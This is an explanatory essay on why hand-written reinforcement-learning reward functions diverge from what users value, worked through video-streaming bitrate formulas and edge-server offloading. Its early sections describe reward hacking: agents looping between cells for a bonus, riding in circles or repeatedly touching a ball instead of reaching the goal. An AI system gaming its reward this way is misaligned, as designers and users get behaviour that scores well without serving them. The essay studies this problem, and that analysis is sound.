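# Why hand-written reward functions fail to track what users value

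## Reward functions, user experience and the streaming example

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by scoring its actions. The program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and a person has to supply it, either by writing it down or by fitting it to data about people. When the system serves users, the reward function stands in for what they value. Hand-written reward functions often do this badly, so the trained system scores well but leaves its users no better off or worse off.

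### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, which covers everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, and the agent takes an action. A transition follows, meaning that the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The reward function R(s, a) gives a number to taking action a in state s. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards scaled down:

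G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of a column of five cells in which an agent can step up or down. The run ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The three middle cells are numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent in cell 3 that steps down gets the reward of 1 immediately. Going straight down is worth 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1, because the reward comes later. If the agent in cell 2 goes up to cell 1 before heading down, it gets only 0.9³, about 0.73, so the best policy is to step down from every cell.

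Other discounts change this. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so an agent in cell 1 or 2 has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1 a detour does not reduce the return, so from cell 2 going up first is as good as going down. Murphy treats the discount, like the reward, as something the designer must choose to reflect the behaviour they want.

Now suppose the designer worries that the agent will take too long to find the bottom cell, and adds a bonus of 0.2 for every entry into cell 2. Starting from cell 1, walking straight down returns 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. Stepping back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever collects 0.2 on every second step, which comes to 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05. The best policy is now to keep moving between those two cells and never reach the bottom. A bonus of 0.15 would have been harmless, because the best policy changes only when the bonus exceeds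 0.19. Similarly, Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

The learning algorithm works correctly in both cases. The designer meant the bonus as encouragement, but the agent receives only the number 0.2.

The reward hypothesis, which Murphy quotes, is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some scalar signal. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Even if it is true, it implies only that a suitable reward function exists, and someone still has to find it.

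### Intended objective and proxy reward

The intended objective is what the designer or the user wants from a system, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward function that the agent actually optimises. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write r* for the designer's preferences over outcomes and r̂ for the proxy, and assume that r* is too complex to write down exactly. One of their examples is an agent that maintains a company's software. The company wants software that works, and the proxy might be the number of automated tests that the code passes.

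Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the same distinction in *Correlated Proxies* and apply it to learned rewards as much as to hand-written ones. In their example, a reward function for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic law and more. Many of these are hard to measure reliably, and the designer would also have to weigh them against each other.

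A proxy is usually a sensible choice when the designer makes it. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues study, the intended objective is a short total commute for all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. That correlation may not hold once an agent has optimised speed.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a reward function, which a designer writes with particular situations in mind, as evidence about the intended reward rather than its definition. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice specifies a robot's reward through a system that recognises types of terrain. She intends a penalty for lava, but her formula doesn't include one. The system gives arbitrary values for lava, so the reward does too, and the robot drives into it.

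Alice knew what she wanted. The designer of a public service knows less, because much of the goal is to satisfy users, and the designer has to guess what satisfies them. The intended objective therefore depends partly on people who never see the reward function.

### Quality of service, quality of experience

Telecommunications engineers use separate terms for what a system delivers and what its users make of it. The older term is quality of service (QoS). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecoms standards, defines it as all the characteristics of a service that bear on its ability to satisfy its users' needs. Brunnström, Beker and colleagues (2013), in *Qualinet White Paper on Definitions of Quality of Experience*, observe that the great majority of QoS research does not conform to this definition. In practice, the term means technical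 measurements of delivery. Timmerer and Hoßfeld, in *O QoE, Where Art Thou?*, list bandwidth, latency, packet loss and jitter (the variation in delay from one packet to the next). For video, the measurements also include bitrate and the time lost to pauses.

Quality of experience, or QoE, is how good a service seems to its user. Brunnström and colleagues, writing for the European research network Qualinet, define it as the "degree of delight or annoyance" that an application or service gives its user. They add that it depends on how far the service meets the user's expectations of usefulness or enjoyment, given that person's personality and current state. The ITU adopted the quoted wording in 2016. Its 2007 definition was based on the "overall acceptability" of a service, which is different because people put up with services that annoy them.

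Quality of experience (QoE) depends heavily on quality of service (QoS), as Brunnström and colleagues acknowledge. But by their definition, two people who receive the same video over the same connection can have different QoE, so technical measurements of delivery alone cannot determine QoE. According to the ITU's *An application guide for the concept of QoE*, many products sold as QoE measurement conflict with the official definition, some because they use only objective measurements.

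Measuring QoE directly requires asking people. The standard summary of their answers is the mean opinion score (MOS). Each member of a panel watches the same clip and rates it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the MOS is the mean of the ratings. *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic* (2026) cites ITU guidance that a panel should have at least 24 people in a laboratory, or at least 35 where the experimenter does not control the surroundings.

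An average hides how much ratings vary. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 give a MOS of 3.4, and so do ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, even though the first clip annoyed two of five people and the second annoyed nobody much. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues argue in *QoE Beyond the MOS* that a mean is not enough for many applications. The term is also ambiguous, because some published scores come from panels and others from models that predict a panel's ratings. The ITU maintains a standard, *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology*, partly so that readers can tell which kind they are looking at.

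Those models exist because panels are slow and expensive. *Quality of Experience in Video Streaming* (Peroni and Gorinsky, 2024) describes the traditional way to build one. Researchers show a series of clips to a small group of raters, average the scores for each clip, and fit a function from measured factors, such as the length of the pauses, to the MOS. The function can then score any viewing session without further ratings. It can also serve as a reward function. The paper's example is Pensieve, which uses reinforcement learning to choose video quality and optimises an existing QoE model.

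### How adaptive streaming works

A streaming provider cuts each video into pieces a few seconds long and stores every piece at several bitrates. The two collections of viewer ratings that Peroni and Gorinsky analyse use pieces of two and four seconds. A higher bitrate means more data per second of video, which allows a sharper picture but makes a larger file. Peroni and Gorinsky describe one set of 13 versions, ranging from 235 kilobits per second at a resolution of 320 × 180 to 16,800 kilobits per second at 3,840 × 2,160. A piece at the highest bitrate takes about seventy times as much data as the same piece at the lowest.

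When someone presses play, the provider sends a file that lists the available bitrates. The player then requests the pieces of the video one at a time. The pieces start and end at the same points at every bitrate, so the player can change bitrate between any two of them. It downloads ahead of what the viewer is watching and keeps the finished pieces in a buffer, measured in seconds of video. The player's adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm picks the bitrate of each piece.

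If the bitrate is too high for the connection, the buffer empties before the next piece of video arrives and the picture freezes, which is called a stall or rebuffering. If the bitrate is too low, playback is smooth but the picture is worse than the connection could have carried.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, who trained an ABR algorithm for Facebook's web video platform, set out the arithmetic for one piece. While the piece downloads, the viewer goes on watching, so the buffer shrinks by the download time. If the download takes longer than the buffer lasts, the buffer empties and playback stalls for the difference. When the piece has fully arrived, the buffer grows by the length of the piece. In symbols, with a buffer of B seconds, a download time of D seconds and a piece L seconds long:

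stall = max(D − B, 0)

new buffer = max(B − D, 0) + L

Take a four-second piece, a buffer of 6 seconds and a steady connection of 3 megabits per second. The player can choose among three bitrates:

| Bitrate chosen | Size of the piece | Download time | Stall | Buffer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 Mbit/s | 6 Mbit | 2 s | none | 8 s |
| 3 Mbit/s | 12 Mbit | 4 s | none | 6 s |
| 6 Mbit/s | 24 Mbit | 8 s | 2 s | 4 s |

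The last column matters because the buffer carries over from one piece to the next. Suppose the player fetches one piece at 1.5 and one at 6 megabits per second. If the smaller piece comes first, the buffer rises to 8 seconds, the larger piece takes exactly 8 seconds to arrive, and the viewer sees no stall. In the opposite order, the viewer waits 2 seconds. A good choice for this piece therefore depends on the pieces after it. It also depends on the connection speed over the next few seconds, which varies in real life and which the player can only predict.

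This makes streaming a natural problem for reinforcement learning. In the system that Mao and colleagues built, the state consists of the predicted bandwidth, the current buffer and the file sizes available for the next piece. The action is a bitrate. The transition combines the buffer update above with the network's next behavior, which their simulator takes from more than 100,000 recorded viewing sessions. The ABR algorithm is the policy. The designer still has to define the reward. Viewers care about both the picture and stalls, but the training algorithm accepts only a single number, so a formula has to combine the two, with a weight on each.

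### Why this example

Most systems with human users are hard to score for several reasons at once. With the self-driving car, a designer would struggle even to measure passenger comfort, let alone decide how many minutes of delay it is worth. Streaming makes measurement much easier because the player records the bitrate of every piece and the length of every stall, so what happened is known once the video has played. Uncertainty about the network makes it harder to find a good policy, but it doesn't affect which of two finished sessions was better.

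Bitrate is exact, but it is not quite the same as the picture quality the viewer sees. Six of the ten QoE models that Peroni and Gorinsky compare have similar linear formulas, and each of the six uses a different measure of picture quality. Anyone can compute these measures from the video, but how much each quantity matters to the viewer remains very uncertain.

Every entry in the table is certain, but the entries don't show whether a viewer would prefer the third row, with its sharper picture and two-second freeze, or the second. A viewer could decide after watching both. A reward function has to score every mixture of picture quality and stalling that might come up in advance, and the agent will then look for the mixture with the highest score. The question for this formula, and for hand-written rewards in general, is when they rank outcomes as users would.

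## What makes a reward function ambiguous

In the streaming example, a designer who knows only that viewers like a sharp picture and dislike stalls can't choose between 3 megabits per second with no stall and 6 with a two-second stall. Suppose the reward for a piece of video is its bitrate minus w for every second of stall. Smooth playback then scores 3 and the sharper picture scores 6 − 2w. Leaving aside the effect on later pieces, the sharper picture scores higher only if w is below 1.5. What the designer knows is equally consistent with w = 1, which favors the sharper picture, and w = 2, which favors smooth playback.

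A reward function is ambiguous when the designer's knowledge of the intended objective fits several reward functions that lead to different behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a framework that makes this exact. Let R* be the true reward function and f(R*) the evidence it produces, such as people's choices or ratings. A designer who sees only the evidence can't rule out any other function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). Let g(R) be the policy that results from optimising R. If every R′ that fits the evidence also gives g(R′) = g(R*), it doesn't matter which one the designer picks. Skalse and colleagues still call the reward "ambiguous" in that case, but ambiguity is a problem for the people who use the system only when some R′ that fits the evidence gives a different policy.

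### Problems that resemble ambiguity

Misspecification is a fault in the reward function, while ambiguity is a gap in the designer's knowledge. If viewers would give up 2 megabits per second to avoid each second of stall, and the designer writes w = 1, the reward function is misspecified and the agent picks the wrong option. The ambiguity is there even if the designer happens to guess w = 2. Guessing under ambiguity often produces misspecification, but so can an oversight, such as the missing lava penalty in Alice's formula.

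Non-identifiability is a limit on a body of data. Suppose a provider's logs come only from connections so fast that playback never stalls. Every value of w fits these logs, and collecting more of them won't help. Ambiguity may have a simpler cause, which is that nobody has asked the viewers yet. Non-identifiability can also be harmless. If a viewer always picks the option with the higher reward, no record of those choices can distinguish a reward function from the same function doubled, but both lead to the same policy. (Non-identifiability is a standing difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.)

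Noise is random error in the reward the agent receives. If the player's clock misreads each stall by up to half a second in either direction, the reward for one session is wrong, but the errors cancel over many sessions. More sessions won't settle whether w should be 1 or 2, however. Noise in people's answers can even reduce ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues compare a rater who always picks the better of two options with one who makes more mistakes when the options are close. Given unlimited answers, the second rater's mistake rate reveals how far apart the options are, while the first rater's answers reveal only which is better. This works only if the mistakes follow a particular formula, and real raters' mistakes may not.

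A reward function can also be correct but too sparse to learn from. If Murphy's column of cells, where the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell, were a thousand cells long, the reward would still define the task perfectly, but an agent that started near the middle and moved at random would take a very long time to find it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two roles of reward, which are to define the task and to supply "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn. A sparse reward fails only in the second role. The usual remedy is to add rewards along the way, but this can damage the definition of the task, as the bonus of 0.2 did in the short column.

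### The task-offloading argument

In *Defining Problem from Solutions*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that designers of future networks will often be unable to define a precise reward function. Their main case is task offloading, in which a user's device hands a computation to one of several nearby computers called edge servers. The user wants the server that gives the best quality of experience. Delay, fees and success rate all matter, but nobody knows how much each one counts or how they combine.

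Suppose server A takes 0.2 seconds and completes 95% of tasks, server B takes 1 second and completes 99%, and both charge the same fee. Let the reward be the success rate in percentage points minus w for each second of delay. Compared with A, B gains 4 points for success and loses 0.8w for delay, so B scores higher if w is below 5 and A scores higher if w is above 5. Liu and colleagues point out that users with urgent tasks may care most about delay, while users with security-sensitive tasks should put success rate first. If the reward uses the same w for everyone, the agent sends one of these groups to the wrong server.

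They describe several sources of difficulty, mostly through variations on this case:

- Some servers may be malicious and steal information, and users can't see the attackers' objectives.
- A task may pass through a chain of servers. The user chooses each link, but can't tell what any single choice was worth because its connection to the final result is unknown.
- If the task is to generate an image, the user's experience depends partly on their taste in painting styles, which is hard to model.
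- In networks that combine satellites, aircraft and ground equipment, many physical factors affect the experience, each by an unknown amount.

Of these examples, taste is a clear case of reward ambiguity. The physical factors are partly ambiguous, since engineers can measure how a satellite link affects delay but still not know how much the delay bothers the user. A user who faces a malicious server knows that they don't want their data stolen but doesn't know what the server will do, which is uncertainty about the environment (or about someone else's reward function). The chain of servers is closer to a sparse reward, since the final result can define the task and the hard part is assigning credit to each step.

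Liu and colleagues also say that the difficulty and the potential for error grow dramatically with the number of factors. They don't measure this, but counting the choices involved supports the claim that both increase. A weighted sum of ten factors has nine independent trade-offs to set, and if factors can interact, there are also 45 pairs to consider. They propose inferring the reward from users' behaviour instead.

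### Testing the argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent optimises the reward function that the designer wrote.
2. The designer has to fix which factors count, how to measure them, how much weight each one gets and what form the combination takes.
3. The designer's knowledge of users doesn't settle these choices.
4. The reward functions that remain possible lead to different behaviour.

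If all four hold, part of how the system treats its users depends on arbitrary choices by the designer.

Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best possible policy, so Premise 1 is an idealisation. This doesn't help the designer much, because more of the formula matters when the policy is imperfect. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that if training is likely to end at an imperfect policy, the reward function has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too.

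The designer can't avoid premise 2 by leaving a factor out, since that amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Abel and colleagues partly solve this with algorithms that don't require anyone to choose weights by hand. The algorithms take a full description of a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies, and return a reward function, if one exists, under which those policies beat all the others. But the designer still has to say which policies are acceptable, and someone who doesn't know whether users would prefer server A or server B can't do that.

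Premise 3 is true in some systems and false in others. Liu and colleagues accept that a simple objective can serve directly as the reward. Even when several factors matter, rough knowledge of w may be enough. In the example with two servers, the designer only needs to know that w is above 5 for urgent tasks and below 5 for sensitive ones. If the device reports the task type, the state can include it and the formula can use a different w for each type. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the general point that the state can absorb weightings that depend on context. So the premise holds only if the relevant context is hidden or the plausible values of w lie on both sides of the break-even point.

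Premise 4 is false for many pairs of reward functions. With these two servers, for example, w = 6 and w = 60 give identical behaviour. There is also some evidence from recommender systems that changing fixed weights can have little effect. Some families of changes to a reward function never alter the best policy.

### Scaling and potential-based shaping

The simplest harmless change to a reward function is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This scales every return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A single reward value, such as 7, therefore has no meaning on its own.

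Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential of any final state is 0. The best policies with the extra reward are exactly the best policies without it, for any choice of Φ.

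To see why, add up the discounted extras along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, so every policy that starts from s₀ gains or loses the same amount.

Two states of Murphy's column are enough to check this. The flat bonus of 0.2 kept the agent looping between cells 1 and 2. We can replace it with a potential of 0.2 for cell 2 and 0 for every other cell, keeping γ = 0.9. Entering cell 2 now earns 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Leaving it one step later subtracts 0.2, which discounts to 0.18, so the loop earns nothing. From cell 2, going straight down returns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and going up first returns about 0.73 − 0.2 = 0.53. Both figures are 0.2 lower than without shaping, so the agent still goes straight down.

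The flat bonus failed because it rewarded the agent for arriving but didn't penalise it for leaving. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes a well-known case from Randløv and Alstrøm, whose agent was learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give a human equivalent. A marathon runner who values beating the previous day's time, and doesn't mind slipping back, does best by alternately getting faster and slower.

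Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping can make the new best policy suboptimal under the original reward. Even a change as simple as adding 0.2 to every reward in the column makes never finishing the best policy. An agent that wanders forever now collects 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while an agent in cell 3 that steps to the bottom collects 1.2 and the run ends.

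Potential-based shaping affects how quickly an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it, provided the second agent's initial estimates of future reward include the potentials. This kind of shaping acts as a hint about where to look, which makes it a safe way to reward intermediate steps.

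Other differences between reward functions are harmless only in a particular environment. Suppose a download has an even chance of stalling. One reward function gives 2 whether or not it stalls, and another gives 4 for smooth playback and 0 for a stall. Both give 2 on average, so an agent would treat them alike. If the network gets worse and the chance of a stall rises to 90%, the averages become 2 and 0.4, and the agent may behave differently under each. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the evidence cannot distinguish between such reward functions, it places essentially no constraint on the expected reward of any action whose consequences change between training and use.

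So premise 4 must also require that the remaining candidates differ by more than these harmless changes. They do in the offloading example, because raising w from 4 to 6 is neither a rescaling nor a potential, and it sends users from server B to server A.

### Whether a correct reward function exists

So far this has assumed that one of the candidates is right and the designer just doesn't know which. If the reward hypothesis is true, a right answer does exist. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the conditions under which it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

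- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so if the same chance of getting C instead is attached to both.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility u for every history, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A reward function could then pay out the change in utility at each step, but the payment might depend on everything that had happened so far. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A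 and B multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t):

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier step can shrink the gap between two futures but can't reverse their order. A Markov reward function that matches the preferences exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and it is then unique up to positive scaling. If a user's preferences satisfied the axioms and a designer knew all of them, the designer would only have to choose the scale of the reward.

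*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. Real users may have such goals. In the offloading case, a user may have no settled view of how many seconds of delay a more secure server is worth. If so, no value of w is correct, and further research on that user won't find one.

Abel and colleagues give examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, the agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and must use each action exactly once. A reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal has to make both actions optimal in both states, so repeating an action is optimal too. In another, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in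 small environments, some of the sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried, so these failures aren't confined to contrived cases. The limits apply to sets and rankings of policies, but not to a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate note that some Markov reward always makes such a policy optimal.

Skalse and Abate show that, when there are several objectives, a scalar Markov reward can reproduce the intended ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes goals that designers plausibly have, such as "minimise delay as long as the average success rate is at least 99%" and "maximise success, and use delay only to break ties".

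*VSPO* (2026) proves that, with a finite list of options, a weighted sum picks the same winner as the tie-breaking rule if the weight on the more important objective is large enough. For servers A and B, any w below 5 correctly picks B. But the threshold depends on the list, so the designer would have to know the options in advance. If the list also includes a server C that completes 98.9% of tasks in 0.1 seconds, w has to be below about 0.11 for B to win.

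Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the reward grows, such as its square root. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, applying such a utility to the return of one Markov reward gives values that no other Markov reward's return can match over all possible histories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward doesn't include that information.

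Objectives with different time horizons are also hard to combine. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses every day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted values of play and work gives 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing one day and then always working, and 1.00 for always playing. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it always plays, which is the worst of the three options.

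### Adding information to the state

The usual reply to these examples is that the state leaves out information the reward needs. If the state records which action the agent took earlier, a Markov reward can express the task of using each action once. Pitis fixes the work and play example by expanding the state, which adds one parameter for each objective. For risk, the missing information is the total reward so far. Ignoring discounting, let the reward at each step be the increase in the square root of that total. The reliable 5 is then worth √5, about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, about 1.66, so the agent takes the reliable option. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this idea by adding a "stock", a running total of past rewards adjusted for discounting. It shows that for many risk-sensitive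 goals the best policy then needs only the current state and the stock.

Adding information to the state often lets a reward function express a requirement, but not always. A reward function can enforce a limit on the total delay within one session, because the state can record the delay so far. It may be unable to express a limit on the average delay over all sessions, because whether one session is acceptable depends on how the others go. Bowling and colleagues show that such requirements can violate independence. An option that meets the requirement is preferred to one that doesn't, but mixing each with the same third option can bring both within the limit and reverse the preference. No reward function can reproduce this ranking, however rich the state, because every reward function ranks gambles by their expected return.

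Designers can also avoid combining everything into a single number. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, and Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that handle priorities and constraints directly. The designer of the offloading system could then drop w and minimise delay subject to a 99% success rate. They would still have to choose 99% over 97%, and that choice is as ambiguous as the choice of w if they don't know how users feel about failed tasks.

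## Setting the weights: the video quality formula

Much of the research on ABR algorithms scores a viewing session with the same linear formula. For a video cut into pieces numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it is

QoE = Σ q(Rₖ) − μ Σ Tₖ − Σ |q(Rₖ₊₁) − q(Rₖ)|

Here Rₖ is the bitrate of piece k, and the function q turns a bitrate into a quality score. Tₖ is how many seconds playback stalls while piece k downloads, and μ is the number of points subtracted for each second of stalling. The last sum subtracts the size of every change in quality from one piece to the next, on the assumption that viewers dislike these changes.

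The last term also has a weight, which is 1. Let q be the bitrate in megabits per second. Ten pieces that alternate between 2.85 and 1.85 have a total quality of 23.5 and lose 9 points for their nine changes, which leaves 14.5. Ten pieces at a constant 1.85 score 18.5. The constant picture therefore scores higher, even though the alternating one is never worse and is better half the time. Some viewers might prefer the constant picture too, but with a weight of 0.5 the alternating session would score higher, at 19.

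*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) takes the formula from MPC, an ABR algorithm that Yin and three co-authors published in 2015. MPC predicts connection speed and picks the bitrate that maximises the formula over the next five pieces. Pensieve uses the formula as a reward instead. After each download, the agent receives that piece's share of the total, which is its quality minus penalties for stalling and for the change in quality from the previous piece. The reward can depend on this change and still be Markov because Pensieve's state includes the previous bitrate.

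### Pensieve's three versions

Mao and colleagues trained and tested Pensieve on three versions of the formula, using a video with six bitrates from 0.3 to 4.3 megabits per second:

- In the linear version, which MPC also used, q is simply the bitrate, and μ is 4.3.
- In the logarithmic version, q is the natural logarithm of the bitrate divided by 0.3, the lowest bitrate available. The stall penalty μ is 2.66.
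- In the high-definition version, q comes from a list. The three lower bitrates score 1, 2 and 3, the three higher ones score 12, 15 and 20, and μ is 8.

Mao and colleagues explain the shapes of these functions. The logarithm is for users who notice an increase in bitrate less when the bitrate is already high, and the list is for users who strongly prefer high definition. They don't explain the stall penalties. In the linear and logarithmic versions, the penalty equals the score of the top bitrate (4.3 and 2.66), so a one-second stall cancels out one piece of video at the top bitrate, or about four seconds. That is easy to remember, but it isn't evidence about viewers. The high-definition version doesn't follow this pattern, because its top score is 20 and its penalty is 8.

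The choice of version changes what viewers see. On a slow mobile connection, the agent trained on the high-definition version first downloaded pieces at 0.3 megabits per second, the worst picture available, to fill the buffer quickly. It then jumped to 1.85, the lowest bitrate that counts as high definition, and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. This is a good plan under the high-definition version, which gives 1.85 a score of 12 and 1.2 a score of only 3. The linear version scores them 1.85 and 1.2, so there is much less reason to accept a very poor picture at the start.

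Mao and colleagues chose several versions because viewers' preferences vary, and because they wanted to show that Pensieve could adapt to different objectives, which it did. On broadband recordings, its average score was 15.5% above that of the best competing algorithm under the linear version, 18.9% under the logarithmic one and 24.6% under the high-definition one. But each comparison scored the algorithms with the formula that Pensieve had trained on, so the results show that Pensieve is good at maximising a given formula, not which of the three a designer should give it.

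### How the ranking flips

Suppose two sessions each consist of ten four-second pieces. In the first, every piece arrives at 2.85 megabits per second, but playback stalls once for 3 seconds. In the second, every piece arrives at 1.85 megabits per second and playback never stalls. The bitrate stays constant within each session, so the last term of the formula is zero for both.

With the linear scale, the first session scores 28.5 − 3μ and the second scores 18.5. They tie when 3μ = 10, so the stalled session wins if μ is below 3.33 and the smooth one wins if μ is above it. With the logarithmic scale, the first session scores 10 × ln(2.85/0.3) − 3μ, or about 22.5 − 3μ, and the second scores about 18.2. The tie is now at μ = 1.44. Here are all three versions, with the penalties that Pensieve used:

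| Quality scale | Sharper session, before the stall penalty | Smooth session | μ at which they tie | Pensieve's μ | Winner at Pensieve's μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 28.5 | 18.5 | 3.33 | 4.3 | Smooth |
| Logarithmic | 22.5 | 18.2 | 1.44 | 2.66 | Smooth |
| High-definition | 150 | 120 | 10 | 8 | Stalled |

Even after setting μ = 2, a designer implicitly decides how much stalls count by choosing a scale. At that value, the stalled session scores higher on the linear scale, 22.5 to 18.5, but lower on the logarithmic scale, 16.5 to 18.2.

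Multiplying μ by a constant would restore the ranking if the scales differed only in their units, such as kilobits instead of megabits. It can't correct for the change from a linear scale to a logarithmic one, because the logarithm makes the relative penalty for a stall depend on how good the picture already is. Pensieve's linear and logarithmic versions agree about the fast connection but can disagree about a slower one, where the choice might be between ten pieces at 1.2 megabits per second with a 3-second stall and ten at 0.3 without one. The linear version gives the stalled session 12 − 12.9 = −0.9 and the smooth one 3, so the smooth one ranks higher. The logarithmic version gives them about 5.9 and 0, so the stalled one ranks higher.

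The effect of the weight also depends on the length of each piece, because the formula adds up quality once per piece but counts stalls in seconds. If the same 40 seconds of video is cut into twenty two-second pieces, the two sessions score 57 − 3μ and 37 on the linear scale, and they tie at μ = 6.67 instead of 3.33. At μ = 4.3 the stalled session now scores higher, although the viewer would see the same thing as before. A stall penalty therefore can't safely be reused in another system without adjusting for piece length.

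Published penalties also differ when the quality scale is the same. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for choosing the network conditions on which to train such agents, uses the linear formula with a default μ of 10. If the stall in the first session lasted 2 seconds instead of 3, that session would score 28.5 − 8.6 = 19.9 with Pensieve's penalty of 4.3, and the sharper picture would rank higher. With a penalty of 10 it would score 8.5, and the smooth session would rank higher. The break-even stall is 2.3 seconds with Pensieve's penalty and 1 second with *GENET*'s, and many real stalls could fall between them.

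### Bitrate and the picture people see

Even with a perfect μ, q might measure the wrong thing. At the same bitrate, a still interview can look much better than a football match. *Comyco* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) compared three measures of picture quality with people's ratings of 450 streamed videos. The correlation with the mean opinion score was 0.480 for bitrate, 0.592 for SSIM, which compares the structure of the compressed image with the original, and 0.689 for VMAF, which Netflix developed to estimate how viewers would judge a picture. These correlations understate how well each measure tracks picture quality, because the ratings also reflect stalls and changes of quality. Their order still suggests that an agent rewarded for bitrate is maximising a poor substitute for the picture quality viewers perceive.

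Huang and colleagues also found that an algorithm optimised for bitrate produced large swings in VMAF during one session. It often ran down its buffer for a slight improvement in the picture, which raises the risk of a stall. Their own ABR algorithm, Comyco, chooses pieces by VMAF. In simulation, its average VMAF was 7.37% higher than Pensieve's, with the same stall time.

Comyco's weights have a better basis than Pensieve's, because Huang and colleagues fitted them to the ratings by linear regression. The fitted formula is

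QoE = 0.8469 × (sum of VMAF) − 28.7959 × (stall seconds) + 0.2979 × (total rise in VMAF) − 1.0610 × (total fall in VMAF)

In this formula, one second of stalling lowers the score as much as a 34-point drop in one piece's VMAF, which runs from 0 to 100. In Pensieve's linear version, a second of stalling lowers the score as much as losing an entire piece at the top bitrate.

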